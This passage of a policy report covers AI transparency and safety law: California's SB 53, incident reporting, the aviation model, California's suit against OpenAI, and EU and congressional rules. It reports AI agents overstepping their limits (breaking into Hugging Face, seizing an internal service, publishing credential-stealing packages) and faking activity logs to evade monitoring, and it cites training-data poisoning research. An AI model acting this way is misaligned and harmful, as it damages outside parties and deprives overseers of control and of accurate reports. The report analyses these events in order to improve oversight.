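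The risk of lawsuits gives companies a real reason to withhold information, but disclosure that leads to a lawsuit does not necessarily harm the public. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a developer that lists its training data may help others sue it. If their claims are valid, secrecy only spares the company from paying for harm it has done. Lawmakers in New York could encourage honest audits by giving employers some legal protection while they fix a biased hiring tool, but applicants the tool had already rejected might then lose a way to seek redress.

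*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence for one of the security risks. It showed that an attacker could have corrupted 0.01% of either of two large collections of training images for $60. Each collection was a public list of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired, so an attacker could buy them and replace the images. But the attack needed the exact addresses, and the transparency index generally asks companies only for their five largest sources of each kind of data.

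Whether a company can safely disclose its safeguards also depends on how much detail it gives. Eight of the 13 companies in the index publicly describe how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which withhold other information on security grounds. An attacker gains little from knowing that staff need two approvals to copy a model, but would benefit from knowing the approvers' names. A company can also disclose that testers broke through a safeguard in 5 of 100 attempts without publishing the methods that worked.

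Public bodies also worry about people gaming their systems. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions to prevent this and to protect safety, law enforcement and commercial interests. If a tax office announced that it checks every claim above £5,000, many cheats would soon claim £4,999 to avoid the check. But it could safely disclose that its software considers nationality, because cheats can't easily change theirs. In the Dutch childcare case, that was one of the facts the public most needed to know.

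Governments can also keep the details of AI use secret across whole fields. The EU's AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk systems but puts those used in policing, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section, as *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) explains. Some of those systems would be less effective if suspects knew how they worked. But the people they affect, such as asylum seekers, are often the least able to refuse them or challenge a decision, so the case for independent inspectors with full access is especially strong.

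Disclosure rules can also discourage people from using AI. Some New York employers stopped using hiring software even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools, but not for jobs in the city. Dropping the software helped applicants only if the recruiters who replaced it were fairer, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit the recruiters.

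## Laws on incident reports, outside checks and shutdown

When only specialists can judge a danger, a government can require companies to give evidence to officials as well as to the public. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets companies that build frontier models decide how to manage severe risks, but requires them to publish their plans, follow them and report certain failures to the state.

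Bommasani and colleagues called this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, describes the dilemma behind it. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while a government that waits for firm evidence may act too late. Rules written for chatbots in 2023 might have missed today's agents, which can work for long periods without supervision. But a government that waited for an agent to shut down a hospital would act only after patients had been harmed.

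Supporters of SB 53 hope that companies' reports will supply the evidence for better rules later. This can happen only if companies report the events that matter and legislators act before the technology has changed too much for that evidence to be useful.

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to test large models thoroughly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. Newsom then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues. A 2025 draft of SB 53 still required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly, but legislators removed them, so the final law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do.

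### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Computing power used for later fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold for such a model. The most demanding duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

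A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including the point at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must describe its approach to outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require it to hire any. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

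A company that violates its own framework breaks the law. This makes promises that used to be voluntary enforceable, but it also rewards vague ones. If one company promises to pause a test after every severe alert and another promises to "take appropriate action", the state could much more easily penalise the first for continuing a test after such an alert.

When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

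Developers need no such report for a model they use only internally. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which also recommends changes to SB 53, points out that a developer can limit what officials learn by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

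All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the model was in internal use. Reports are confidential, and from 2027 the Office must produce an anonymized annual summary.

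SB 53 also protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, to a high standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these warnings and update the employee each month on the company's response.

But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered contractors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final law leaves them out, so a contractor who reviews security alerts at an AI company has to rely on general employment law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises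 late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million shortly before they passed the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. If the state caught one breach in ten, the expected fine per breach would be at most $100,000, probably less than a year's pay for one engineer at a leading AI company. The penalty clause names only large developers, so it doesn't apply to a smaller developer that fails to report an incident.

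### Why the July incident did not count

SB 53 met its first hard case within seven months, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | What happened in July 2026 |
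|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), resulting in death or injury | No known injury |
| Actual harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents faked parts of their activity logs, but the increase in risk is a matter of judgment |

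The incident fails the first three tests because nobody was hurt. The fourth requires no injury, and the case for applying it is stronger than Snow suggests. The fourth test excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Reporting would then depend on whether the faked logs and unauthorised attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI says a developer can't judge this with confidence, and a company that is unsure has an obvious reason to decide it need not report.

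SB 53 also applies only to incidents involving frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The public doesn't know whether the research model behind most of the attack passed that threshold. As training methods improve, models below the threshold may become as dangerous as those above it.

The gap in the law was partly a choice, because late amendments had limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm. The Institute for Law & AI proposes making four events reportable whether or not they cause harm:

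- someone gains unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or changes or copies them;
- a model gets around its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own;
- a model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

Developers would also have to report near misses and any other event they consider important to public safety. This duty would apply to all their general-purpose models, including those still in training.

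OpenAI's own chronology shows how much difference a reporting deadline could have made. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A 15-day deadline would have required a report by mid-June, almost a month before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. A 15-day deadline for reporting that would have expired on 20 July, after the attack was over, while a 48-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

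Even a prompt report would have helped only if someone in the state government had understood it and persuaded or ordered OpenAI to stop the test. OpenAI's own staff had the same information and let it continue.

Constantin reports that OpenAI has also called for a wider law. In August it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, and it wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. But OpenAI's definition of a serious incident focuses on conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. This covers the attack on Hugging Face but seems to leave out the earlier takeover of OpenAI's own service, which was one of the best warnings.

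With a very wide definition, officials could easily miss the important reports among all the others. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its incidents, and a rule that caught one in 100,000 would have produced some 4,800 reports. The events on the Institute's list are easier to recognise than "increased risk". But a model "gets around its developer's controls" both when it escapes to the internet and when it edits a file it was told to leave alone, so regulators would have to say how serious an evasion must be to require a report.

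### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the reports and issues alerts about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

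Operators must immediately report accidents, and some serious incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight, to a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board. The Board can demand records and testimony. It is separate from the regulator, so it can criticise the regulator's rules. It can recommend changes but can't impose them.

Under a similar arrangement for AI, an OpenAI employee could have reported the agents' behaviour in May to a body that would not punish the company. That body could have alerted Anthropic and Meta, whose models also broke into outside systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, a public investigator would have chosen its own questions, whereas METR agreed its questions with OpenAI.

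Even if the incident had qualified under SB 53, a report to the state would not have alerted Anthropic. Officials may share incident reports with other parts of government but not with other developers, the Institute for Law & AI notes. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the incident publicly. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report, Anthropic might have continued its tests.

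The comparison with aviation has limits. Removing names from a report protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few leading AI companies that a description of the test might identify the company. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report hazards because they share their aircraft's risks, while the harm from an AI company's systems can often fall on other people.

Immunity is also harder to justify for a company than for a pilot who made an honest mistake. But a company that expects the state to use its reports in court will be careful about what it reports. Evidence from California should soon show how much this matters.

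### California's lawsuit and new proposals

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that OpenAI pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

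California's case against OpenAI relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, these penalties would total $200,000, but courts can count in other ways. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

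The figure of 80 supports giving an investigator legal powers, since the state learned something that neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's publications had revealed. But the state then used what OpenAI had told it against the company, which aviation's separate reporting system is designed to prevent. A confidential system for reporting near misses might have given officials the same number sooner, without giving them grounds for a penalty.

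California has also begun to set up outside checks on AI, through two laws Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity. On 18 September, Newsom ordered agencies to put both laws into effect faster and asked for further proposals, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports. The proposals he sought included a shutdown mechanism, an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

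Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a system in which the state would set safety standards and license outside organisations to test models against them. The state could revoke the licence of any organisation that lacked independence or skill, and might assign the evaluations itself so that companies no longer chose their own examiners. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

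The state could also order a shutdown if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened. If the Office had also helped to issue the order, it would be reviewing its own decision, whereas in aviation a separate body does the review.

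A legal power to stop a model is of little use to officials who don't know that the model is doing harm. By the time OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already cut them off. An order on 20 July might have protected OpenAI's own network, where agents were still active, but only an earlier report could have helped Hugging Face. California also couldn't easily stop a model once people had copied its weights to computers around the world. The recommendations address part of the technical problem by requiring developers to show that they can shut down their models.

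Another proposal would let the state limit the use of AI to design its successors, and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Random Lengths News describes the worry that models could improve one another without human input until people no longer understood or controlled the process. The disclosure rule seems easier to apply than a limit. AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, so officials enforcing a limit would have to decide where ordinary assistance ends and designing a successor begins.

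None of these recommendations is law. Newsom leaves office in January, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### New York, Illinois, the European Union and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows much of California's model but is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, as the first American law to require outside safety auditors. Illinois's emergency management agency administers the law, according to KPMG. KPMG's comparison of the three state laws defines a critical safety incident much as California does, so a faster deadline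 may not help if the next escape also injures nobody.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

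OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it isn't clear that the Act itself required this. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI says "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the attack broke none. The Commission's guidelines and its voluntary code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. The code gives companies five days to report one. Neither document binds a court, though OpenAI has signed the code.

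The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack. The Act may have required the report only because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part.

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health website in June. It may have treated the Hugging Face incident, which it did report, differently because it was unsure about the rule or because it thought that incident was already too public to leave out.

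In the US Congress, three major proposals were pending in early December 2026, as the publication Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require before a disaster:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
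- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but none of the current proposals would override stronger state laws. President Trump, who has rejected calls for new regulation, would normally have to sign any of them into law.

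The table compares these arrangements with aviation:

| Arrangement | What companies report | To whom and how fast | Who checks | Who can stop the model or aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical incident | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an appropriate authority, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No compulsory outside check | A court, if the attorney general sues under general law |
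| California, November proposals | More kinds of incident | State agencies, 48 hours for critical ones | Licensed outside organisations | State officials, with court review |
| New York, from 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | No compulsory outside audit | A court, under general law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to SB 53 | Emergency management agency | Outside auditors | A court, under general law |
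| European Union | Serious incidents | AI Office, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, which can evaluate models itself | The Commission, by restricting or withdrawing a model from the EU market |
| Federal proposals | Depends on the bill | New Commerce Department regulator | Evaluations, in one bill by officials inside companies | The federal government |
| American aviation | Accidents and some serious incidents; near misses voluntarily | Safety Board, immediately; NASA, ten days for protection from penalties | An independent investigator | The Federal Aviation Administration |

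### Cost, capture and false reassurance

Opponents of these laws worry first about cost and competition. Suppose it costs a developer $10 million a year to have an outside team work inside the company. That is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. Even if both can afford to comply, the rule may help the larger one stay ahead.

SB 53 spares smaller companies the most expensive duties. Its main requirements are documents that leading developers mostly published already, so they probably add little cost. The exemption is also a risk because smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic dangers, as the legislature acknowledged in its findings. A threshold based on a model's tested abilities would match the danger better than one based on revenue, but a company wouldn't know whether it was covered until it had built and tested the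 model.

Several states and the EU may require separate reports on the same incident, with different deadlines and definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, which should make the rules easier to combine. SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. Duplicate reports would add work, but that burden is small compared with the harm an escaped model could cause.

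Auditors may also become too close to the companies they check. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with AI companies so they can continue working with them. METR had already acknowledged that concern for future access affected how it wrote its report on OpenAI. If the state assigned auditors to companies, this pressure would ease, because auditors would no longer have to please a company to get more work.

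Licensing auditors wouldn't change the fact that few people have the necessary skills and that they move between companies, research groups and government. Since working on the Carnegie guide, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, and a regulator needs staff who understand the technology. But a state that licenses auditors should also publish their past employers and set a waiting period before they can work for a company they have examined.

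The objection most relevant to public trust is that official reports could falsely reassure people. California's officials are due to begin issuing summaries of critical safety incidents in January 2027. Under the current definition, the first summary could truthfully count no incidents at OpenAI in 2026, even though the company says it lost control of its agents more than 80 times that year. A reader who didn't know the definition would conclude that nothing serious had happened. California could avoid this by printing the definition beside the count and adding the number of near misses it knows about. It could also state plainly that it can't yet measure safety.

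### The case that the laws are too weak

Other critics think these laws leave too much to the companies, which write their own frameworks, assess their own models and decide whether an incident qualifies. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original, stricter one. Tech Policy Press faults the 2025 California report for saying nothing substantial about liability, the duty to pay for harm.

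Liability would give companies a reason to prevent harms that no regulator had foreseen. It would also avoid some of the guesswork in writing detailed rules. But as the earlier calculation about fines showed, a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less when the possible damage exceeds its assets. Compulsory insurance could help with moderately large harms, but for the worst ones a government would still need to inspect the company in advance.

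Defenders of SB 53 reply that a modest law was a sensible start. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, and predicted that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Within ten months, which is fairly quick for a legislature, California had laws on auditors and a proposal for compulsory checks.

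This reply has a weakness, because SB 53 didn't supply the evidence that prompted the change. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI chose to disclose its role. If the victim had been one of the smaller organisations that noticed nothing when Anthropic's models entered their systems, California might still have no reason to act. A law that begins by gathering evidence needs a wide reporting duty from the start, even if it leaves most other decisions to companies. That duty is also the easiest part of the law to strengthen, since a careful developer would collect the information anyway.

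With stronger powers, officials could shut down a harmless model that hospitals or emergency services depended on, or threaten a shutdown to punish a company that had criticised them. The proposed court review and the duty to use the mildest effective measure would limit these risks. Courts would still have to decide quickly on technical evidence that might come mostly from the developer, so they would need their own experts.

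### Effects so far

Publishing safety frameworks has given outsiders something specific to check. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 in connection with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI disputed the allegation. But the major developers had begun publishing frameworks before SB 53 passed, so the law did not start the practice.

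Other effects are expected but not yet observed. New York's law hasn't taken effect, California's licensed auditors and shutdown orders aren't yet in use, and nobody has yet shown that outside audits under Illinois's law make a model safer. The EU's rule may have helped produce one incident report, but it didn't produce one about RubyGems. No evidence yet shows that any of these laws has prevented a disaster, and several years without one would provide very little, for the same reasons that rare failures are hard to test.

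Governments could sooner find out whether companies report what they should. Suppose that over a year companies report 40 incidents, while journalists, victims and researchers independently find 20, of which 10 are also in the companies' reports. Companies have then reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. If outsiders' discoveries are typical, the true total is about

40 × 20 / 10 = 80

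and 40 remain unreported or uncounted by companies. The estimate is probably too low, because outsiders find the most visible incidents and companies are likelier to report those too. An incident inside a company's own network might appear on neither list, so inspectors would also have to choose a sample of test records and search it themselves.
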